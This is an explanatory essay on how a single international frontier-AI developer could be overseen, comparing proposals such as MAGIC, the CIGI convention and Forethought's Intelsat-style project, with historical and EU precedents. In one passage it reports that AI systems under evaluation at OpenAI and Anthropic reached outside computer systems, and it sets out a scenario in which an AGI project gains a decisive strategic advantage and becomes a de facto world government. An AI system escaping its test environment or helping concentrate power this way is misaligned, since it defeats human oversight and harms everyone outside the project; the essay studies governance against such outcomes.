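# Oversight, courts and democratic accountability for a single global AI developer

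## What is a single global AI developer, and what does it mean to hold one to account?

A single global AI developer would be an international body with the sole legal right, or the sole practical ability, to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No such body exists. Today, a small number of competing private companies build frontier systems under widely varying national rules. Several researchers have proposed that governments replace this competition with one joint project. They usually have in mind the future development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all economically useful human work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. A body that built such systems alone would hold a great deal of power, and it is not obvious who could check it.

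These proposals differ from ordinary scientific cooperation because they are exclusive. The philosopher William MacAskill observes in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that plans for an international project to manage AI risk generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. He would prefer to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, but is unsure whether this is technically feasible. Many people also call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different organizational concepts that the phrase covers. CERN has no power to stop physicists from working elsewhere, and a shared AI laboratory that worked alongside private companies would not be a single developer.

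A single developer could hold a legal monopoly, under a treaty that forbids everyone else to train frontier models, or a practical one, without an explicit ban, because nobody else can get the necessary computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a practical monopoly could arise within one country. If the US government centralized AGI development, the President could use the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of essential supplies, which might amount to a ban on frontier training runs outside the project. An international version would need the agreement of relatively few states. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites International Telecommunication Union figures that the United States, China and the European Union account for over half of the world's most powerful data centers, while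 more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. States outside a treaty-based monopoly could at least cite the treaty, but those outside a monopoly based on control of chips might have no such text.

A single developer would also differ from an inspector or a licensing body because it would train AI systems itself. An inspectorate would examine systems that others had built, and a licensing body would decide whether others may build them. The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear activities through on-site inspections, design verification and environmental sampling, as the legal scholar Jianyun Huang describes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). The developer would hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and that anyone with enough computing power can run. It would write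 the model specification, which states how the system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. If it also licensed frontier AI, it would be judging its own work.

### The case for a monopoly

Supporters give two main reasons. The first is that a monopoly would end racing. When several developers compete, each has a reason to skimp on safety work, because the more careful one may fall behind. The same logic applies between countries. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that pausing AI development would give China an advantage. A sole developer has no rivals, so it can delay without falling behind.

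The other reason is that someone has to be able to slow development if dangerous capabilities arrive faster than safety research can deal with them, and one governing board can order a pause more easily than a dozen competing firms can agree on one. Critics of the industry are no longer the only ones who want this ability. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that an international organization should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo reported. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing global development would likely be a good thing if it were possible.

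However, neither reason is enough to justify a monopoly. OpenAI wants an organization that coordinates developers, and some of the experts Fortune mentions favor something closer to nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual constraint. A treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence would also end the race. The argument for a single developer therefore also has to assume that one project is easier to keep within limits than many projects under inspection. This may be true, but a monopoly would still need inspectors to find secret projects outside it.

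### The first AGI project as a de facto world government

The most far-reaching worry about such a project concerns what it could turn into. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in January 2026, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that alignment is achievable, i.e., that developers can make an AI system reliably follow the goals and rules they choose. The first project to build AGI must then decide which constitution or model specification the system follows.
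2. The most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including where the specification is unclear and where someone wants to change it. The project then controls the behavior of its AGI, and of the later systems which that AGI helps to build.
3. Suppose also that a large intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI systems, and so speed up their own improvement. AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence.
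4. Unless other actors intervene quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that it might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.
5. At that point the project determines what happens next for the world. It might hand power back, for example by giving the model weights to political leaders, but this would be its own choice.

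How likely this is depends on how fast AI progresses, how long rapid progress lasts, and how far the explosion can proceed without help from outside the project. Independent chip suppliers, for example, keep some leverage over a project that must keep buying from them. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that, on present evidence, nobody can rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. There is some evidence on speed. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic based its June statement on internal evidence of "recursive self-improvement". But this is a company's account of its own work, and it has little bearing on concentration.

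A legal monopoly might well slow AI development, which is one of the main reasons to have one, but it increases concentration by design. One common way for a technological lead to disappear is for competitors to catch up, and a treaty that grants a sole right to develop frontier AI forbids them from doing so.

It also matters who the developer is. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up as a world government, because its home government starts with far more hard power and can monitor or seize the company. A project run by a single government has no higher authority over it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until they got access to the weights. A consortium of governments is harder to pressure because it has more hard power, may include the whole semiconductor supply chain, and leaves fewer potential adversaries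 outside.

Yet the two authors prefer a multilateral project to a national one, because several governments with real control can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. Bringing many governments into one project replaces external checks with internal ones, so the value of the arrangement depends on how well the internal checks work. Step 2 may move too quickly here, because a board can have final authority on paper while the people who run the training and hold the weights have actual control.

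MacAskill and Hadshar say they hold their conclusions about governance weakly. They claim only that the scenario makes certain features more desirable, such as a coalition of democracies under an interim charter, not that these features are best all things considered. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, and lists concentration of power among his main hesitations. Someone who doubts the world-government scenario could still want strong checks, because even if progress were slow, a single developer would be the world's only supplier of an important technology.

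### What accountability means

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave the most widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or the public.

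Suppose the developer's director approves a training run above a limit set by the member states. The member-state council (the organ in which governments vote on the body's decisions) demands an explanation. It questions the director and the engineers, concludes that the decision broke the rules, and dismisses the director. This example meets every element of the definition. Merely publishing a report about the training run would have been transparency, which Bovens treats as useful to accountability but insufficient for it, because the developer would not have to answer to anyone in particular. A rule that the council must approve each large training run beforehand is a control on the director. It becomes part of an accountability relationship once someone can later ask whether the director obeyed it.

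The definition doesn't specify who "the actor" is. Bovens discusses what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which hundreds of people contribute to a decision and a forum may struggle to find anyone responsible for it. The forum could hold the whole organization to account, or its head, or each individual for their own part. A great many people contribute to a frontier model, so if a charter names only "the organization" as accountable, every person inside it may escape accountability.

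It also leaves open who is entitled to be the forum. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) contrasts two answers. In a delegation model, the power-holder answers to those who entrusted it with power, while in a participation model it answers to those affected by its actions. For a global developer, the first group might be a few dozen governments, and the second is everyone.

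### Which checks a monopoly weakens

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms that operate in world politics, some of them without any formal institution behind them.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | Typical sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organization | Dismissal, or narrower duties |
| Supervisory | Outside principals, such as member states | New instructions or limits on the mandate |
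| Fiscal | Funders | Withholding money |
| Legal | Courts and similar bodies | Annulling a decision, or penalties |
| Market | Customers and investors | Taking their business or capital elsewhere |
| Peer | Comparable organizations | Criticism and refusal to cooperate |
| Public reputational | The wider public and other observers | Loss of standing |

Having a single developer would weaken the market mechanism of accountability most. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time and disabled both models for all users for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Those users had other developers to turn to. Customers of a sole developer would have none, so they could not credibly threaten to leave. If states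 financed the developer, private investors could not discipline it either.

However, the loss of commercial pressure is partly intended. Customers reward capability and speed at least as readily as caution, and the pressure that disciplines AI companies also makes them race. Anyone who wants a monopoly in order to end racing has already decided to give up much of this check, and needs something to replace it.

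A single global AI developer could not be held to account by comparison with its peers, because it would have none. Biometric Update reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI systems under evaluation had reached outside computer systems. Because two companies had such cases, an outsider can begin to ask whether one firm was careless or the whole field tests its models badly. Economists call regulation by such comparisons yardstick competition, and it is impossible with only one developer. Universities and government testing institutes could still criticize the developer's methods, but none of them would have built a comparable system.

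Reputation is also a weaker check on a developer with no competitors. A sole developer would attract intense public attention, which helps. But with no other developer for comparison, the public could not easily tell whether a given accident rate was bad or the best anyone could manage. A poor reputation would also drive away few customers, and not many recruits, since researchers who wanted to work on frontier AI would have only one possible employer.

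Under the fiscal mechanism, member states that fund the developer can hold it to account by refusing to pay. But if the developer sells access to the only frontier AI in the world, it may earn far more than its members contribute, and the threat to withhold contributions would lose its force. The mechanism's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the revenue went to the developer or directly to its members.

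Hierarchical, supervisory and legal accountability do not depend on rivals. A board can dismiss the director of a monopoly, states can rewrite its mandate, and a court with jurisdiction can annul its decisions. But a monopoly makes these checks harder to use. Where developers compete, overseers can learn from rivals whether a safety measure is feasible and what it costs. Overseers of a single developer would have to trust its claims or pay for their own expertise. The harshest sanctions would also hurt those who impose them, because member states that closed the only developer would cut off their own supply. Accountability would therefore depend mostly on these formal mechanisms, while overseers would have less information and weaker threats than in a competitive field.

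### Where governments stand

As of December 2026, the main intergovernmental initiatives concern standards, testing, incident reports and access to the technology, and none is a joint developer.

The initiative closest to a new institution is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. The version on the Finnish president's website lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international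 body to oversee AI development* (2026), so he has an inspector in mind. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The absence of the United States and China matters most because so much of the computing power is there.

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). This body would not build AI systems either.

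The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and in September 2026 it released a brief on the loss of human control (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual two-day meeting, next due in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a non-negotiating format with no new money from the UN's regular budget.

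At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". But the summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

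China's initiative has gone further in legal form. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims are international cooperation and global governance. Kazakhstan backs both this organization and the Nordic-led Call, so the two camps overlap. Huang has sketched a more ambitious version with a shared pool of computing power and a facility for evaluating frontier models, but he does not propose giving it the sole right to develop them.

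France, which was not on the September list, published its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and the developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to shut models down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked effective enforcement.

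The nearest thing to joint development is EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on "sovereign" AI. The French presidency announced it on 2 December alongside its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). Because EFAI is regional, it would add another competitor if it produced frontier models at all.

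## What checks do the existing proposals contain?

### A precedent from 1946

The closest precedent for a single global AI developer is a plan for atomic energy, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium. It alone would run the plants that could make material for bombs, while national bodies would do less dangerous work under license.

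The advisers concluded that leaving the plants in national hands and sending inspectors would not work. Governments would keep competing, and inspectors would have to catch people who understood the technology better than they did. An Authority that did the research itself would know what to look for. Some supporters of a single AI developer now make a similar argument.

The plan's main protection against a takeover was to spread the Authority's plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would have gained no decisive lead, and the seizure would have warned other countries. This would have protected states from one another, but it gave nobody a way to challenge the Authority.

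The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. He added punishments for states that broke the rules and insisted that no state should be able to veto them. That December, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report along these lines, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority recommended one general limit on the agency, that it should interfere as little as necessary with national atomic programs and economic plans.

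The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons before any system of control. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, also objected that international ownership would let the agency interfere in the Soviet economy. The Soviets expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority in any such body. The Commission reported a deadlock in May 1948. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November, but it never took effect.

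The two sides had many other reasons to distrust each other, so weak checks on the agency cannot explain the failure alone. But the dispute shows a trade-off, because a veto would have let a great power escape punishment but was also the only reliable check for a state that expected always to be outvoted. If the designers of an AI body want to remove the veto to enforce the rules, they need to offer such states something in its place.

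### The AI proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a secure international facility that would be the only one allowed to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such training everywhere else. *Taking control*, by Miotti and Wasil (2023), gives the same consortium regulatory duties as well, including setting the computing limits and certifying national regulators.

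*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a joint laboratory as only one part of a wider arrangement. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. States would need no common rules for the least risky systems, and companies could build the next tier under license. Only the joint laboratory could build systems in the third tier, and nobody could build those in the fourth until safety methods improved. The laboratory's monopoly would therefore cover more or fewer systems as assessments of their risk changed.

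*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) models the project on the satellite consortium Intelsat and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Nine founding countries, including the United States, would agree to stop frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI for them.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a different kind of institution, mainly European and without a monopoly. The proposal is still useful here because it describes the institution's internal organization in more detail than the others do.

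The summaries of two further plans describe their aims more clearly than the bodies that would carry them out. Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a world with one AGI and a global agency as its main controller. His executive summary names "mechanisms for democratic accountability and access" as a core element of the agency, and lists the limits of democratic accountability and the centralization of power among ten challenges to the proposal. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, calls for an international oversight system that does not collapse over time. It specifies what the system must achieve but not who would hold it accountable.

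### Who would govern the developer?

Every design gives member states some role, but the designs differ considerably in how much states could decide. In the CIGI proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a council of states would set the risk thresholds, choose priorities for joint development and decide on enforcement. A separate agency would write standards and monitor compliance. The laboratory could train a system above the licensing limit only if the agency recommended it, the council authorized it, and the potential global benefits justified it. So the head of the laboratory could not lawfully start such a training run alone. However, the proposal includes no voting rule for the council, and it is hard to judge how well the council would restrain anyone without knowing how many states could block a decision.

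MacAskill does propose one. Countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on a board of governors and vote in proportion to their equity, which would give the United States a majority on ordinary questions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include:

- which company gets the development contract
- constraints on the model specification, for example that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person
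- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

In the main proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, counted by country. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes by equity. Counting by country protects the smaller founders from being outvoted by the largest investor and a few allies, so whoever turned the draft into a real treaty would need to restore the condition.

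The board's power to choose the contractor is a check that the other designs lack. If one company hid problems, the board could threaten to hire another, which would restore some of the market pressure that a monopoly removes. The threat probably works best early on, because companies that lose the contract would have to stop frontier training in member countries, and after a few years they might not be able to take over.

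MAGIC has much less of a governing structure. Miotti and Wasil claim that it would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but they describe only a meeting of signatories at least once a year, where governments would discuss how the treaty was working, share information about risks and consider changes to the computing limit. Neither MAGIC paper describes a standing board, a voting rule or a procedure for dismissing the head of the consortium. The papers may leave out a board only because nearly every international organization has one.

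A more serious problem is that MAGIC would decide the scope of its own monopoly. Miotti and Wasil make the consortium responsible for setting and updating the limit above which nobody else may train AI. Lowering the limit over time makes technical sense, because better algorithms make a given amount of computing power more dangerous. But each reduction would bring more of the AI industry under MAGIC's exclusive control. The yearly meeting might restrain this, but only if the signatories could overrule the consortium, and Miotti and Wasil provide only for discussion.

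In the European design, a Member Representative Board of national politicians would appoint and replace the Executive Director and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but stay out of daily operations. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists because they think AI is already political and that a board that looked neutral would invite hidden influence. They also want the board to work "without formal external oversight", so voters would have to hold it to account through their own governments.

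Under this arrangement, each country would nominate one representative, but a supermajority would have to approve the nominee, which could weaken that link. The approval requirement might keep out unqualified or compromised people, but it would also let other governments reject a representative who was likely to ask awkward questions.

### Courts and parliaments

Of the AI designs covered here, only the CIGI convention has anything like a court. Its adjudicator would hear disputes between states and cases from places that lack adequate laws of their own, for instance on liability. Hearing those cases might give some injured people a forum they would not otherwise have.

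But the adjudicator would be weak against the institution itself. It would send its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties, and the council would decide what to do. It would also apply legal frameworks that the council had adopted. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not list a power to annul a council decision or to stop the laboratory. If a state complained that the council had wrongly authorized a training run, and the adjudicator agreed, the council would still decide whether to act on the recommendation.

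MacAskill's draft treaty contains no court. The board would vote on enforcement, on amendments, and on whether a non-member country is in good standing. Non-members in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that lost this standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade. A non-member that thought the board had misjudged it would have nowhere to appeal and no vote on the board.

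The European institution might be subject to judicial review as a side effect of its legal form. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships. They chose this form for its flexibility and speed, but it would also bring the institution under EU law, and the EU's courts can review binding acts of EU bodies. The European Court of Auditors reports each year on existing Joint Undertakings. A global developer would inherit none of these checks, so its founders would have to negotiate each one from scratch.

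A commenter on the summary of *A Narrow Path* suggested giving the regulator the power to shut down companies' systems in an emergency, because companies might hesitate to do so themselves when it is expensive. Companies could then sue for damages if the regulator acted needlessly. This is only a forum comment, but it shows how a court could limit an agency's power without slowing it down, because companies would sue after the emergency.

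None of the four designs that describe their governing bodies includes a parliament. The closest is the CIGI proposal, under which the council may "conduct deliberative assemblies", presumably meetings in which citizens discuss a question and give advice. The council would decide whether to hold one, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say that it must respond to the assembly's conclusions. Six European countries created a fuller set of checks when they pooled their coal and steel industries in 1952. They gave the new executive a council of ministers, a court and a parliamentary assembly that could dismiss the executive. That community was regional and its members had just agreed to integrate their economies, so its example doesn't show that the whole world could do the same.

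### Who would inspect the inspectors?

Several of the proposals would have the developer, or a body alongside it, closely monitor everyone else, but few of these specify who would oversee the developer.

In MacAskill's draft, a member country would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation). It would also have to accept oversight to show that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. He does not propose outside inspectors for the project's own, larger training runs. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether the project had built AGI, but he doesn't say who would appoint it. Physical safeguards, such as kill switches and divided model weights, would restrain a member that tried to seize the project, but would do less to restrain the project itself if all its members were willing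 to ignore what it was doing.

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil criticize the voluntary safety policies of AI companies because each company decides for itself what level of risk is worth taking. They would require companies to provide positive evidence that a system is safe, and have government inspectors verify it. Their rule for MAGIC is looser, allowing it to build powerful systems once its own researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence of safety. Without rivals, MAGIC would have less reason than a company to convince itself that an unsafe system was safe, but its researchers would be judging work their careers depended on, and world leaders would rely heavily on those researchers for advice.

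Hausenloy and colleagues mention "a monitoring agency" that would make sure developers used the best safety techniques, but they don't explain whether it would cover MAGIC or stand outside it. They also say that an auditing mechanism similar to the IAEA could complement the consortium. But they mainly argue that auditing a system after it is built is too late, because a model could become dangerous during training, and they conclude that one facility should do all the building under constant oversight. This argument supports earlier inspection, but the facility would still need an inspector who works for someone else.

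The CIGI proposal separates the jobs better. A scientific commission would assess how risky different kinds of AI are, an agency would set and enforce standards, and the laboratory would build the AI. The people assessing danger would therefore not be the ones running the training. The agency's listed monitoring duties cover states and firms but not the laboratory. The omission may be accidental, since the appendix is short, and it would be easy to fix.

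Petropoulos and colleagues propose the most developed internal audit. Their Mission Alignment Board would examine strategic matters and publish parts of its evaluations without interference from management. A Scaling and Deployment Board of experts, outside the Executive Director's authority, would advise on releases and audit the institution's safety rules. But the same experts would help write these rules and share responsibility for making sure staff followed them every day, so if the rules failed, the experts would be auditing their own work.

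### Staff and publication

The MAGIC paper goes into more detail about secrecy than about oversight. Hausenloy and colleagues list biometric access controls, video surveillance, security patrols, specialized encrypted hardware, isolation from the internet, background checks, "lifestyle monitoring" of scientists and strict non-disclosure agreements. They would also vet research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from signatory countries. Much of this is justified, because a thief who copied the model weights could undo the arrangement. But although the paper presents MAGIC as an improvement on today's "closed-door" companies, it does not list what governments or the public would be entitled to see.

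Two related papers propose whistleblower protections. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, includes them in a draft treaty that would leave the enforcing agency to later negotiations. Miotti and Wasil include them in the national systems that governments would use to detect AI emergencies before MAGIC exists. Neither proposal clearly protects a consortium employee who wants to report the consortium. Whistleblower laws are usually national, and an international body may fall outside them unless its charter provides otherwise.

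Petropoulos and colleagues would build whistleblower protections into the institution. They also want it to publish safety assessments and disclose the capabilities and goals of its models, including models still in training. The institution could withhold information only for security reasons, and hiding information without such a reason could end a research program. MacAskill and the CIGI group list neither protections for staff nor a duty to publish.

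### Why the checks are thin

The gaps exist partly because this work is at an early stage. MacAskill describes his proposal as closer to work in progress than a normal publication, and expects to be wrong about most of the specifics. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and the detailed rules for enforcing a ban. But the early stage of the work cannot fully explain why MAGIC has rules for monitoring scientists' private lives and none for choosing their director. People tend to work first on the problems that worry them most, and here the main worries were rogue AI, theft and racing.

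MacAskill puts feasibility first among his criteria, and gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would refuse to join otherwise. He concedes that the small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but suspects that the realistic alternative is one country deciding everything. He also expects countries that join to demand checks and balances, since each would fear domination by the others. This seems plausible for the founding members, but is less reassuring for people in countries outside the project, who would not be at the negotiations.

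Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving most new institutions to later protocols so that states can agree quickly on a basic convention. They want the first protocol, which would create the laboratory, to deal with public safety. Their list of possible protocols includes a separate one on preventing concentrations of power. They note that governments can negotiate several agreements at once, but if talks on that protocol stalled, the world could end up with the monopoly but not the agreement meant to restrain it.

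Only Petropoulos and colleagues argue directly that some oversight does harm. They claim that public institutions often audit small expenses closely while nobody answers for large strategic decisions, and that added bureaucracy damaged DARPA, the US defense research agency. They would give politicians control of strategy and leave daily work to managers. They also propose a Responsible Governance Plan, which would set triggers in advance for adding new checks as AI becomes more capable. This sensibly avoids imposing heavy oversight before it is needed. But the Mission Alignment Board would draft the plan and the Member Representative Board would approve it, so the institution would largely decide for itself when it had become dangerous enough to need more supervision.

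The table below compares the four designs that describe their organs. "None" means that the proposal does not provide for the check.

| Proposal | Council or board | Court | Parliament or assembly | Inspector or auditor of the developer | Staff protection | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil) | Yearly meeting of signatories | None | None | Mentioned, not described | In national systems only | Vetting before research is shared |
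| CIGI convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Council authorizes large training runs | Adjudicator, which advises the council | Assemblies that the council may hold | Risk assessment by a separate commission; no listed inspection of the laboratory | None | None |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Board with votes by equity | None | None | None | None | None |
| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues), not a monopoly | Board of national politicians | None of its own; EU courts through its legal form | None | Two expert boards; EU auditors through its legal form | Whistleblower protections | Partly public audits and safety assessments |

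## Can an international body be democratic, and must it be?

The designs for a single developer give votes to governments and none to citizens. Whether this is a defect depends on what an international body owes to the people it affects. Political scientists have debated this question for decades, mostly about the European Union. Critics say the EU has a democratic deficit, meaning it exercises public power without enough control by the people subject to it. Critics and defenders both rely on facts about the EU, so we can check whether the same facts would hold for a frontier AI monopoly.

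### Too large for popular control?

In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, the political theorist Robert Dahl (1999) argued that an international organization is not a democracy and probably cannot be one. He pointed out that citizens have little control over foreign policy even in well-established democracies. The issues are remote from daily life, few people know much about them, and leaders usually decide. An international body is even further removed from citizens. To control it, they would need parties that compete across borders, a shared public debate, and more information than most people have time to absorb.

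In earlier work Dahl had described a dilemma of size: a larger political unit can deal with larger problems, but each citizen has less influence over it. He suggested calling international organizations bureaucratic bargaining systems, in which political leaders and officials make deals. He accepted that some are worth having, but he wanted people to count the loss of popular control as a drawback and not hide it by calling these organizations democratic.

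A single AI developer would be as large as a political unit can get, and its work would be harder to follow than trade policy. The yearly meeting of governments that Miotti and Wasil propose for MAGIC would not count as democratic oversight by Dahl's standard. But his premise that people tend to ignore distant institutions fits AI less well, because they might pay close attention to one that affected their jobs and safety.

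*A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999), an economist's reply in the same book, adds that it is unclear what democratic governance of an international organization would mean. Its members often differ vastly in population, and they are usually not all democracies. One vote per country gives a citizen of a tiny state far more influence than a citizen of India, while one vote per person would let a few populous countries decide most things.

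### The defense of the EU

The EU's two best-known defenders, Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik, accept that it does not look much like a parliamentary democracy, but think this is mostly fine.

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that elected politicians struggle to make credible long-term promises because they face an election every few years and cannot bind their successors. Handing a task to an independent agency makes a promise more credible. For example, if several governments agree to fine industrial polluters, each is tempted to go easy on its own firms, and a supranational regulator makes this harder. Supporters of a joint AI project could make a similar case, because governments that promise not to race are also tempted to cheat.

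Majone wants such agencies to stick to problems where a good solution leaves nobody worse off. He fears that majorities would use them to redistribute wealth instead. He observes that most European voters support economic integration but oppose political integration, and concludes that the democratic deficit is "democratically justified". As procedural remedies, he proposes that agencies give reasons for their decisions, follow clear public rules, and face review by courts.

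Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’*, relies more on the limits to the EU's power. As he described them in 2002:

- The EU deals mainly with economic activity that crosses borders. Taxation, welfare, defense, policing and education stay largely with national governments.
- Its budget cannot exceed about 1.3% of GDP, and its members must periodically renew its main spending programs by unanimous consent.
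- It has about one-fortieth as many staff as the comparable part of the US federal government, and no police or army. National administrations therefore carry out most of its rules.
- Its members can change the treaties only unanimously. An ordinary directive needs between 74% and 100% of the weighted votes in the council of national ministers, and usually the consent of other EU bodies too.
- Governments can opt out of some policies, or cooperate in smaller groups.

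Elected governments also instruct their representatives in Brussels and can recall them. Moravcsik argues that so many national officials and legislators take part that nobody in the EU can monopolize information. He adds that democracies routinely insulate courts, central banks and regulators from politics at home, because most citizens have no time to become experts, minorities need protection, and well-organized interests often capture open political processes. The EU specializes in these insulated tasks, so it looks less democratic than a national government, which handles other tasks too.

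Majone and Moravcsik are both uneasy about the European Central Bank. Majone sees some justification for its independence, but notes that politicians can change its status only by amending a treaty, that it has its own income, and that its only formal accountability requirement is an annual report. Moravcsik considers it more independent of political pressure than any known national central bank, and sees no compelling reason for this. A single AI developer would probably resemble the bank more than any other EU institution, because the bank combines a technical mandate with treaty protection and its own money.

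In essays for *Democracy and Constitutionalism in the European Union*, they both extend their argument beyond Europe and reject national democracy as the standard for international organizations in general.

### The demand for an opposition

Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, concede that courts and food-safety agencies may work best without political interference, and that EU policies may be fairly close to what the median voter wants. But they argue that good policies today don't guarantee good policies later. People who live under a benevolent ruler who answers to nobody have no way to keep him benevolent or to choose a benevolent successor.

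Follesdal and Hix argue that democracy requires voters to have a choice between rival leaders with rival policies. People form their views partly by hearing parties argue, so a policy that suits the public now might lose support after a proper debate. Moravcsik thinks wider participation would achieve little because voters care so little about the issues the EU handles. Follesdal and Hix reply that voters are unlikely to care about an issue when no party fights over it.

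When citizens see no visible opposition, they also find it hard to reject current policies without rejecting the whole system. Follesdal and Hix see this in the growth of anti-EU parties. The danger would be greater for an AI monopoly. If voters in a member country could not replace the developer's leaders, they might elect a government that promised to leave and start its own frontier project, and the race would resume.

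Follesdal and Hix also question whether Majone's category of policies without losers covers much of what the EU does. They arrange policies on a scale that runs from court rulings and product standards, through interest rates and competition policy, then most market regulation, to spending, which has obvious winners and losers. In a reply to Moravcsik, Majone (2018) calls participation and debate counterproductive on redistributive questions, and cites the endless discussions about EU farm policy. But even if debate has worked badly for farm policy, someone has to divide the money, and it is hard to see why unelected experts would have a better claim to do so.

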